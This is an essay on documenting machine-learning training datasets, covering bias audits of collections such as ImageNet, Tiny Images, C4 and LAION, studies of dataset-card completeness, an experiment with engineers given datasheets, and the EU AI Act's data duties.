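In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should set aside money for documentation at the start of a project and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget. This is meant to avoid "documentation debt", their term for having an undocumented dataset that is too large to document afterwards.

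Training datasets grew quickly between 2018 and 2020. Google trained BERT on 16 gigabytes of text in 2018, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes in 2020. At about six bytes a word, GPT-3's text comes to about 95 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 90 years to read BERT's text and more than 3,000 years to read GPT-3's.

Thorough documentation therefore can't mean reading everything, even for a collection that now seems small. Makers can read a random sample, but it can easily miss rare material. If one page in 10,000 demeans a certain group, a corpus of 100 million pages would contain about 10,000 such pages, yet a random sample of 10,000 pages would have a 37% chance of including none of them. Bender and colleagues do not say how much checking is enough, so their rule sets no definite maximum size.

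They also argue that a larger share of the web is not a fairer picture of humanity, because people drop out at each stage between having an opinion and appearing in a dataset:

- **Access.** Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries.
- **Staying online.** Harassment drives people off websites. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them.
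- **Crawling.** Programs that collect pages by following links are less likely to find blogs with few links, such as those where older people discuss age discrimination.
- **Filtering.** OpenAI built a classifier to pick out web pages similar to those in GPT-2's training data, and used it to select text for GPT-3.

In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have found that 8.8% to 15% are women or girls.

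Bender and colleagues conclude from this that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in such datasets than in the general population. Their figures make this plausible but do not establish it. Reddit's users chose the links for GPT-2's data, but other people wrote many of the linked pages, and young men do not all think alike. Bender and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from another study, which counted 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data.

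The shortage of women's writing is a sampling skew, even where harassment caused it, and adding more writing by women would reduce it. The problem with the banned forums is prejudice in the text itself. OpenAI could have described its collection rule accurately in a datasheet without noticing either problem, because the rule is only about links.

Bender and colleagues argue that testing the finished model cannot fully replace knowing the data. An auditor has to decide in advance which groups to test for, and most start from the categories protected by American law. The software auditors use to score text for toxicity can itself be biased, since some of it gives higher scores to sentences merely because they mention a marginalised group.

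### The people who commission the labels

In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America because its software did not accept their names as real. A developer might call this under-representation and add more Indigenous names to the training data. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, accept that this diagnosis is not wrong, but they think it hides questions such as whether Facebook needs a real-name rule and who decides which names count as real. In their view, talk of bias often conceals the power of the people who commission data.

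They apply this to the workers who label data. These annotators usually work with categories and instructions that a client has given them, and a platform can ban those who don't comply. Yet much research treats annotators' opinions as a source of error and looks for ways to correct them. Miceli and colleagues interviewed workers in Argentina who earned about $1.80 an hour, and a retired Venezuelan woman whose monthly pension was worth about one dollar. Someone in her position has good reason not to tell a client that a category is insulting.

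Suppose the employer in the hiring example pays outside annotators to judge its 1,000 applications again, and instructs them to mark anyone with a two-year career break as unsuitable. If more women than men have taken such breaks to raise children, they will mark more women as unsuitable. The annotators will agree with one another almost perfectly, and a data statement could describe their age, gender and training in full without revealing the problem. A reader would need to see the instructions and know who wrote them.

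Miceli and colleagues also question the distinction in datasheets between a dataset's creators and its users. The distinction suits a public collection such as ImageNet, but many companies order data made to their own specifications, so the "user" has in effect designed the dataset. Miceli and colleagues want documentation to record how the work was organised and who had the power to make decisions. They recognise that companies might resist, because clients often regard such details as trade secrets.

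Their paper is a commentary, and the interviews illustrate the argument but don't measure how much bias comes from instructions. Annotators' own views also affect the labels, as other studies have found for offensive and sexist language. A researcher could compare the two influences by changing only the annotators, then only the instructions, and seeing which changed the labels more.

Their claim that data never represent an absolute truth also makes it hard to say that prejudiced recruiters got the women's labels wrong, since the labels can be wrong only if there is some truth about who is suitable for a job. But the advice to look at the client as well as the annotator does not depend on that claim.

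### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet shows how an instruction can carry prejudice into a dataset. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They searched the web for pictures of each category, then asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk service to click on every picture that matched it. If the category was a slur, following this instruction meant attaching the slur to people's photographs.

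The makers had tried to prevent this in 2009 by removing every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but some offensive categories had no such warning. A decade later, Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen let people upload photographs of themselves and see how a system trained on ImageNet classified them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* recounts how this exposed the labels to a general audience.

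In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, some of whom had helped create ImageNet, audited all 2,832 of its categories for people. Twelve graduate students from four countries marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, or if applying it to someone could cause offence, as with labels for religion or sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories (56%), which contained 600,040 images.

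The team then asked whether anyone could recognise the remaining 1,239 categories by sight. A photograph cannot show that someone is a philanthropist, for example, so annotators who label people that way are relying on stereotypes. Only 158 categories passed this check, and the team recommended that developers use no others when training systems to recognise people.

Some accounts exaggerate the scale of the problem. Paullada and colleagues write that Crawford and Paglen uncovered "millions" of images of people with offensive labels, but ImageNet's categories for people contained fewer than 1.2 million images in total. Most researchers also use a subset of 1,000 categories, of which only three are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Models trained on this subset did not learn the offensive labels, although the bridegroom images had ImageNet's geographical skew.

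The labels in the full collection were prejudiced, so balancing the photographs by country would only have attached the same insults to a wider range of people. A datasheet might well have missed the prejudice, even though the published questions cover offensive material. The makers could have answered in good faith that they had removed the offensive categories, because in 2009 they thought they had. Someone needed to reread the list, preferably someone who had not built the filter.

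Even that would have left some questions to judgement. Yang and colleagues say that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let the public report further categories. Even if their twelve students agreed that a word was safe, that didn't make it sensible to guess from someone's face whether the word applied to them.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, were the first to audit Tiny Images, another collection built on WordNet, with 79 million pictures in about 76,000 categories. They found slurs for Black people and for women among the category names, counted the pictures under each, and printed samples. After journalists reported on a draft of the paper, the dataset's makers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the whole collection.

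*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the makers' explanation that the dataset was very large and its pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, could be too small for people to recognise. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have cleaned the pictures, but it doesn't explain why the slurs stayed in the labels. At two seconds for each of the 76,000 labels, one person could have found the slurs in about 42 hours, roughly a working week.

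Tiny Images is the clearest case in which a datasheet written by the creators could have revealed prejudice, provided that they read the list of labels before answering the datasheet's question about offensive content. They took the labels from an existing database, so they may never have had a reason to read the list.

Tiny Images remained influential after its withdrawal because other researchers had already drawn CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections for testing image classifiers, from it. Prabhu and Birhane also found that a collection from the Chinese company Tencent still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's audit had flagged.

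In the same paper they examined ImageNet's popular 1,000-category subset, which has almost no categories for people but many pictures of them. They used software to estimate age, gender and nudity in the images, then used the results to guide a search by hand. They found voyeuristic pictures of women, including some taken on beaches without consent, under labels such as "bikini". They could identify some of the women by name with a reverse image search. Answering a datasheet's question about consent should have revealed the problem, since the dataset's makers had not asked anyone in the pictures for permission.

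A year after these findings, *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) still described that subset as one of the most popular datasets in the field. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* suggests that people may keep using a dataset after learning of its harms because it is familiar, efficient or the easiest to obtain.

### Audits of web text and captions

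To make the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a large collection of web text, Google discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words. Most of the words concern sex, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. Bender and colleagues objected that this filter would also remove pages by and for gay people, who use some of the words about themselves, but they did not measure the effect.

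Jesse Dodge and colleagues did so in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) by recovering the pages the filter had removed. Using software to estimate dialect, they found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

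The resulting sampling skew came from a judgement about which words are indecent that ignored who was using them. C4's makers had already published the rule, so a datasheet would have added little unless they had also compared what the filter removed with what it kept. Datasheets include a question about preprocessing, but a maker can answer it fully by describing the filter.

BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that Google used to train BERT, had a simpler fault. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent, who had not created the dataset, wrote a datasheet for it in 2021, six years after its release. They found that only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were unique and that romance novels were heavily over-represented. This is mostly skew, which the dataset's creators could have found by counting. The case also shows that outsiders can use the datasheet questions to plan an audit, at least when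 they have access to the data.

Audits of LAION, a series of datasets of captioned web images, found prejudice that grew with scale. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) criticised the first large version, which had 400 million image-caption pairs, for misogyny, pornography and stereotypes. In 2023 Abeba Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector over captions from that version and from a later one with about two billion English pairs. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger version.

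If the creators had gathered more of the same mixture, the number of hateful captions would have risen but the rate would not. The detector makes mistakes, so the difference between the versions is more reliable than either rate alone. A datasheet from the creators would have included the change only if they had run a similar test on both versions.

A newer audit, *Data Caricatures* (2025), found both kinds of fault in the same data. Nicholas Deas and colleagues examined 12 open collections used to train language models and found that African American Language was scarce in all of them. They also asked people to judge examples of it, and more than a quarter of those from C4 seemed inappropriate for a language model to produce or likely to reinforce stereotypes.

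Collecting more text in the dialect from the same sources would reduce the shortage but might also add more caricatures. A dataset's creators would have needed readers who knew the dialect well to notice the caricatures, and few datasheet teams are likely to have such readers.

### Replies to the case for selection

Defenders of large web collections can answer that the people who select data have prejudices too. Archives have this problem as a model for selection. The surviving government records of apartheid South Africa, for example, omit both what officials destroyed and what archivists chose not to keep. C4's word list was also an attempt at careful selection, but it removed writing by the people whom selection is supposed to protect.

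Jo and Gebru acknowledge that the people who select training data hold power. Publishing a selection policy lets others dispute specific choices, though it does not make those choices fair. Developers who use whatever data is available do not avoid the problem, because other people's choices, such as those of Reddit's users, then determine what the model learns.

The objection that selective collection limits a model's capability is harder to answer. Jo and Gebru accept that careful collection is expensive, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that language models had kept improving as their training data grew. In one result they cite, a system that had first learned from a large body of unlabelled text needed only 1% of the labelled examples to match another system trained on 10%. This result supports large collections even from the standpoint of documentation, since a smaller labelled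 set is easier to check.

Selective collection might help or hurt minority languages. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on 104 languages did better on four languages with little data than models trained on comparable amounts of text in one language. But they also cite a survey that generally found better results from single-language models when developers adapted the design or added data in that language. A strict limit on dataset size could remove the benefit of training on many languages, while careful collection in a neglected language could improve single-language models.

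In 2021 Bender and colleagues could discount some of the gains from scale by arguing that models were exploiting patterns in tests without understanding language. Even if they were right, that is now a poor reason to dismiss the ability lost by training on less data, because models trained on very large collections do skilled professional work. Nobody has shown that a corpus small enough to document thoroughly could produce a model of similar ability. Developers could still follow the rule of collecting only as much data as they can document for the much smaller datasets they use in fine-tuning, where some prejudice also enters.

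Outside audits have a different weakness. Auditors can examine only the data they can obtain. Prabhu and Birhane describe JFT-300M, a Google collection of more than 300 million images that researchers outside the company could not inspect. In Open Images, a related public collection, Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children used without consent. They suspected that JFT-300M had similar problems but could not check.

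Outside audits that rely on public data can favor companies that keep their datasets private. The makers of Tiny Images faced public criticism because anyone could search its labels, while a company with the same slurs in a private dataset would have faced none. Prabhu and Birhane propose that ethics boards review large datasets while their makers are still compiling them. This review would not depend on a public release, so it could cover private datasets, but only if companies had to submit to it.

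Text datasets have the same problem. OpenAI did not publicly release GPT-3's training data, so the researchers who counted documents from banned forums had to examine GPT-2's data instead. They could still learn something about GPT-3 because OpenAI had used GPT-2's data to choose text for GPT-3's. For most current models, outsiders depend on what the developers disclose.

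## Whether documentation is written, read and acted on

For documentation to reduce bias, someone has to write it and include the information that matters about bias. Another developer then has to read it, understand what it means for their project, and do something differently as a result. If each step happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would happen only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.328). Researchers have measured whether documentation is written much more thoroughly than they have measured the other steps.

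### How many datasets come with documentation

On Hugging Face, creators can attach a dataset card, a page of documentation for which the site's community suggests headings. Yang, Liang and Zou report in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) that the site had 24,065 datasets on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a file for a card, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so 7,433 datasets, or 31%, had any documentation.

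Popular datasets were much more likely to have cards. The documented 31% accounted for 95% of downloads, and 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so a developer who downloaded a dataset usually got a card with it. These figures don't show that documentation attracts users, because creators may take more trouble over datasets they expect many people to use, and other people may write cards for datasets that are already popular.

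These figures are old, and Hugging Face has since grown about twentyfold, to the 500,000 datasets reported in *CroissantMiner*. A newer count covers models instead of datasets. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, the equivalent document for a trained model.

### What the documents say about bias

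Yang and colleagues used software to find the five suggested sections in the 7,433 cards and check whether they contained anything. For comparison, they did the same for datasets on GitHub, a site for sharing code that has no standard card. The table gives the share of documents with each section filled in:

| Section | What creators describe | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary, tasks, languages | 46% | 62% |
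| Dataset structure | Format, fields, division into training and test data | 34% | 9% |
| Dataset creation | Reasons, sources, annotators, sensitive information | 15% | 8% |
| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases, other limitations | 8% | 2% |
| Additional information | Makers, licence, citation | 58% | 62% |

Only 8% of the Hugging Face cards had the section that covers bias. Most datasets had no card, so this is about 2.5% of all the datasets on the site. The true share of cards that mention bias may be somewhat higher, because the software searched for particular headings and would have missed a warning placed elsewhere. The paper's discussion puts the share at about 2% of cards, but this looks like a mix-up with the section's share of the text in the 100 most downloaded cards, which was 2.1%.

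Of those 100 cards, 86 had something in all five sections. Yang and colleagues found that creators who wrote about bias mainly discussed the balance of groups in the data and problems with how the data were collected or labelled. In one card, the creators reported that women made up less than half the speakers in most languages, which helps a developer see where to look for sampling skew. Another card's creators addressed historical prejudice by warning that the "social biases of the time" might appear in the data, but they did not say whom the data demean or how.

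Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, a study first published in 2023, checked for the information itself. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four sites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository) and read the page from which users download the data. Most of the items they looked for came from the datasheet questions:

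| Information on the download page | All 100 datasets | 25 on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% | 92% |
| What each record is | 92% | 100% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% |
| Why the makers created the dataset | 57% | 64% |
| How they collected the data | 53% | 52% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% | 32% |
| When they collected it | 19% | 4% |
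| Who sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 11% | 44% |
| Offensive or otherwise dangerous content, or biases | 3% | 12% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% | 8% |

Creators wrote most about how to use the data and least about the stages at which prejudice could have entered. Only three of the 100 datasets had a page that warned about bias. Not all of them needed a warning, since only 38 concerned people, but even if all three warnings were for those 38, they would cover only 8% of them. A paper that introduced a dataset might contain more information than the download page, but a developer would have to find the paper.

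The two studies seem to disagree about popular datasets on Hugging Face. In one, 86 of the top 100 cards had text in the section on biases and limitations. In the other, by Rondina and colleagues, only 3 of 25 pages had information about danger or bias. The dates and samples differ, but the difference in tests probably matters more. The software used in the first study could count almost any text under the right heading, whereas Rondina and colleagues looked for the information itself. A site could therefore report high completion rates while its users learned little about bias.

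The sites' forms affect what dataset creators write. Hugging Face was the only site where any page identified who had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and its dataset card has tags for this. All the OpenML and UC Irvine pages had licence information, which those sites include in their standard descriptions. A compulsory box for bias would probably get more answers too, but filling it in would take more work than choosing a tag, because creators would have to research, for example, how recruiters might have misjudged women.

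A full description may still omit the reasons behind a dataset. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, a commentary prompted by new disclosure laws, Orr (2026) argues that dataset makers improvise and later describe their work as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers then cannot tell that other decisions were possible. The employer in the hiring example might write that experienced recruiters assessed every applicant, without telling readers worried about prejudice that a manager had proposed hiding the applicants' names and been overruled.

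### What companies disclose about their largest models

The companies behind the best-known AI systems publish little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to publish and partly because the test was harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only 9 were unchanged, and some of the others were stricter than before.

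Twenty indicators are about data. Companies averaged 31% on the 12 that cover how they acquired it and 15% on the five that cover its properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether any outsider can inspect it, and whether the description is detailed enough to reproduce it. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on those five. IBM met all five, and without IBM the average would be about 8%.

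Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But they point out that such pressures cannot explain the huge differences between companies, so much of the secrecy must be a choice. IBM's full marks support this, at least for companies that sell mainly to other businesses.

But a company could get full marks on data without mentioning bias, because none of the 20 indicators covers it. The closest are two indicators on languages and on instructions to people who produced new data. The first could reveal that speakers of some languages are scarce, and the second covers the kind of detail that Miceli and colleagues wanted documented.

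The index covers models from the first half of 2025, and newer evidence shows no better disclosure for openly released models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases in August 2026. Developers call such models "open" because anyone can download them, but none of the 16 came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that did release its model's training data along with the model.

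### Boyd's experiment with 23 engineers

Download figures do not show whether anyone reads the cards. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's popularity from its card, then deleted the usage instructions from the model's input to estimate their value. The predicted popularity fell from 0.392 to 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they did not remove the instructions from any real card and count the downloads, so this is weak evidence that readers cared about them.

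Boyd's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence. In July 2020 she used a meetup group, online forums and referrals to recruit 23 people who worked with machine-learning data, offering each a $40 gift card for an hour's session. Twelve were employees and eight were students, and the group averaged 3.5 years' experience.

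Boyd gave each participant 171 photographs of faces and a brief from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that could detect faces in its shops and, later, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd described the photographs as a random sample of a larger dataset, but she had chosen them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Participants had about 25 minutes to explore the material and plan what to do, thinking aloud while she recorded their screens.

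Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet based on the questions by Gebru and colleagues. Boyd wrote it using facts about the photographs' real source and some invented details. It stated that the data reflected the mostly male and white users of the website they came from, and that the people photographed had not necessarily consented. It did not mention the shoppers' privacy or the dangers of predicting crime, two further problems that Boyd had built into the brief.

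Afterwards she interviewed everyone, starting with general questions about their plans and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each participant first raised one:

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
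| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues more often and at an earlier stage of the session. She used stages because she found the moment of noticing too ambiguous to time in minutes. Ten of the 11 engineers with datasheets read at least part of the datasheet, and the one who did not was the only participant who never raised an issue.

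The difference between 7 of 11 (64%) and 4 of 12 (33%) is large, but the groups were very small. If datasheets had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about 22% of such experiments, by Fisher's exact test. The gap is also smaller for bias alone. Boyd's breakdown lists five unprompted mentions of biased training data in the group with datasheets and four in the group without.

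The datasheet deserves more credit when judged by what people had on their screens, since four of the seven were looking at it when they raised their first issue. One of them read that the photographs came from the website Photobucket and reasoned that the data would share the site's demographics. Bender and Friedman hoped data statements would prompt this kind of inference.

Another participant joked that much of the datasheet was irrelevant, but admitted to "starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. A bare "no" can therefore be useful when makers use it to admit that they left something undone, rather than to deny that there was any problem, as in the 2021 face datasheet. Documentation can also reassure people too soon. A third participant took the datasheet's existence as a sign that others had already aired some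 of the concerns, but went on to read it critically.

The test was easier than real work. Boyd's datasheet disclosed the skew, which few real cards would do. The session took place during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. And the planted bias was sampling skew, which anyone could see by scrolling through the photographs. Participants did not have to work out that prejudiced people had produced the labels, so the experiment did not test whether a datasheet helps with that harder problem.

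### From noticing to deciding

Boyd could not compare the groups at this stage because participants made too few decisions on their own, and many proposed remedies only when she asked. All four participants who considered finding a different dataset had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing more about the data's origin gave them the confidence to reject it. But this is only one of many comparisons she could have made between the groups, and one engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project.

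People who agreed that the photographs were unbalanced disagreed about how to correct them. Four wanted the data to match the shops' locations or customers, and four wanted equal numbers from each group. Others wanted it to match the American population or the population of criminals, or wanted the software to be equally accurate for everyone. Some people named more than one of these aims. If 10% of a shop's customers were Black, matching its customers would make the dataset 10% Black, while including equal numbers from four racial groups would make it 25% Black. A datasheet can report the current share, but people still have to decide which target to use.

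Some of the proposed remedies were poor. Two engineers considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One looked for software to do it, while the other dropped the idea after remembering that facial features differ too. Noticing a skew therefore does not guarantee a better dataset. None of the participants built a model that Boyd could test.

Boyd's results also suggest that a manager who asked about ethical issues at the right time might get many of the same answers without a long document. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named at least one ethical issue by the end of the interview, five of them only after she asked directly. Most of them evidently knew enough to see a problem but had not thought to look for one, or had not considered it part of the task. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people might say "no" out of habit if the question became routine.

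### Documentation in workplaces

Three of Boyd's participants opened the datasheet, exclaimed at its length and moved on, even though they had 25 minutes and little to do except look at what she had given them. All three returned to it when they had questions about the data, but an employee with a deadline might not.

Developers want better documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine-learning systems. The same study found that documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for teams to understand the data. Outdated and incomplete documents were a major concern, so developers who read them may have good reason not to rely on them.

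People who write documentation often avoid the difficult parts. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Yang and colleagues cite Hugging Face's research with users, which found that the limitations section was the hardest to write. These findings come mainly from work on model cards. Dataset creators may behave differently, but the low completion rates for bias suggest that they have similar difficulties.

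*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests several possible reasons: developers may not know about the guidelines, may not understand them, may not be interested, or may think them irrelevant to their model. The remedy depends on the reason. Clearer questions and worked examples would help developers who do not understand what "bias" covers, but would do little for those who see no point in answering. Requiring those developers to fill in a form might only produce meaningless answers.

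Fear may be another reason. One of Boyd's participants stressed the need to be able to "raise your voice without losing your job". Boyd proposes that employers make noticing ethical problems part of engineers' duties and reward it in reviews and promotions, though her experiment did not test this.

Engineers could also make documentation harder to ignore by turning it into requirements, which are formal statements of what a system must do and within what limits. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, searched ten datasheets and ten model cards for material that could become requirements. They found a good deal, though the documents were repetitive and varied in detail. The hiring file's datasheet might say, for instance, that one recruiter judged each applicant and nobody checked the verdicts. The requirement could then be that nobody trains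 a model on the file until two other people have judged 200 of the applications again. A tester can check whether that has happened, which is much harder with a general warning about bias.

Peng and colleagues looked for good examples, including the film-review datasheet by Gebru and colleagues, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary documents. They also extracted the requirements themselves, so the study doesn't show whether a busy product team would extract and follow them.

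### Whether models become less biased

None of these studies measured whether documentation led to a less biased model. The counts cover only what people write, and Boyd's experiment ended at the planning stage. General trends cannot show this either, because there are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness over time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The evidence for public audits is better, since error rates fell after *Gender Shades*.

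An experiment could test this by combining Boyd's method with the deliberate damage that Ceccon and colleagues did to datasets. Researchers would ask engineers to build a model for screening job applicants and assign them at random to receive one of the following:

- the data alone
- the data and a technical description with nothing about people or bias
- the data and a candid datasheet of the same length
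- the data and a direct question about whom it might lead them to treat unfairly

Half the engineers in each group would get a file with too few women but correct labels. The others would get a file with equal numbers of men and women, but with some suitable women labelled unsuitable. The datasheet for the second file should include facts such as who judged the applicants and whether they saw names, but not say that the labels are biased, since few real dataset creators would know this. Everyone would have the same budget, which they could spend on more applicants' records (the right remedy for the first file) or on having new assessors rejudge the existing applications (the right remedy for the second).

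The researchers would then test every model on applicants whose labels they had left undamaged, and compare the equal opportunity gaps and overall accuracy. They should compare everyone who received a datasheet, including those who never opened it, with everyone who did not receive one. If they counted only the people who read it, they might credit the datasheet with the effect of being a careful engineer. Records of what each person opened, noticed and bought would show at which step the datasheet stopped having an effect.

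Such a study would have to be much larger than Boyd's. It would need a little over 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in noticing as large as hers. Detecting a narrowing of the equal opportunity gap by half a standard deviation would take about 63 people per group, or about 500 across the eight combinations of file and material. Engineers' time is expensive, but a large company could afford this.

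The results could distinguish between several views that fit the current evidence equally well. If datasheets narrow the gap only for the file with too few women, they would be a remedy for sampling skew but not for prejudiced labels. If they help more engineers notice the problem but don't change what those engineers buy, better advice on remedies would be more useful than better descriptions. If the direct question works just as well, there would be little reason to ask every engineer to read a long document.

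This design would test only the benefit to people who use datasets. Gebru and colleagues also wanted datasheets to make creators think before they collect any data. Researchers could test that by asking teams to produce a set of labelled applications from scratch and showing half the teams the datasheet questions at the start. An independent panel that could not see the applicants' names would then judge the same applications. If the questions work as intended, the teams that saw them should produce labels closer to the panel's, especially on applications from women.

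## Whether the law should require dataset documentation

Supporters of compulsory documentation argue that only the law can obtain information about training data on behalf of, say, a woman whom a hiring model rejects. She has no contract with the people who made the dataset. She probably doesn't know which dataset it was, and they could ignore her if she asked for its datasheet. The employer that bought the model could insist on seeing the datasheet, but it may never learn that the model rejected a good applicant.

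Supporters of a legal requirement can point to the patchy results of voluntary documentation. In 2023, fewer than a third of the datasets on Hugging Face had documentation, and large developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, though partly because the test had become harder. A rule that bound every company would also reduce the advantage that secrecy now gives companies over more open rivals.

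Opponents reply that training data are trade secrets, that small makers cannot afford the paperwork, and that companies will fill in forms without changing anything. The strength of these objections depends on what a law requires and who can read the documentation. The European Union's and California's laws on training data differ a good deal on both points.

### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties fall on a system's "provider", usually the company that developed it. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the employer and the lender in the earlier examples would both be developing high-risk systems. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI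 models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of these duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Duty | Original date | Date now | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data and confidential documentation, for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Same | In force |
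| The same, for older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | Same | Not yet due |
| Data quality and technical documentation, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| The same, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

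Some systems will escape the high-risk duties even after 2027. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, this exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that design to private employers without documenting its data. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

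### What Article 10 demands

Article 10 of the Act sets out what providers of high-risk systems must do about training, validation and test data. The amended wording is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Its main duties differ in which kind of fault they can reach:

| What providers must do | Sampling skew | Historical prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Use data that are "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose | Yes | No, since data can faithfully represent an unequal society |
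| Allow for the place and setting in which people will use the system | Yes | Rarely |
| Identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance | Yes | Only where prejudice kept people out of the records |
| Make the data free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Rarely | Prejudiced labels, if someone recognises them as errors |
| Set out assumptions about what the data measure | Rarely | Yes, for poor proxy measures |
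| Look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or rights, and act on them | Yes | Yes, as far as discrimination law reaches |

The duties on representativeness would catch many of the failures described earlier. The developers of the disease-tracking system in Abuja would have had to ask whether edited American and British English suited Nigerian tweets. Article 10 also mentions the "appropriate statistical properties" of data about particular groups, which leaves room for farm workers to make up a larger share of the data than their 1% share of borrowers.

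These duties would not rule out the hiring file that accurately records the effects of poorer girls' schools, because it is representative and free of errors. The file of prejudiced recruiters' judgments contains errors, but Article 10 does not specifically require the employer to have anyone judge the applications again.

The duty to set out assumptions is more promising. A datasheet's writer says what the label is, but a provider must also say what it is supposed to measure. The makers of the hospital software would have had to write that they used patients' costs to measure their need for care, and many doctors would have questioned that. An employer would have to write that a recruiter's verdict measures suitability, which might at least lead someone to ask how recruiters reach their verdicts.

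The duty to look for bias depends on what the law already counts as discrimination. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a model marks down graduates of the girls' schools, the employer might have to justify this even though its records are accurate. The same duty would cover less in American lending, because the CFPB's 2026 rule rejects liability for neutral practices with unequal effects.

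Article 10 pays special attention to systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, as the lender's refusals do.

Ceccon and colleagues complain that policy on data bias is vague and that the law leaves companies to guess how much checking is enough. An employer could count the men and women in its file, confirm that the recruiters followed their instructions, and report that it had found no bias. The Data Bias Profile would give the employer some numbers to report but would not include the history behind them.

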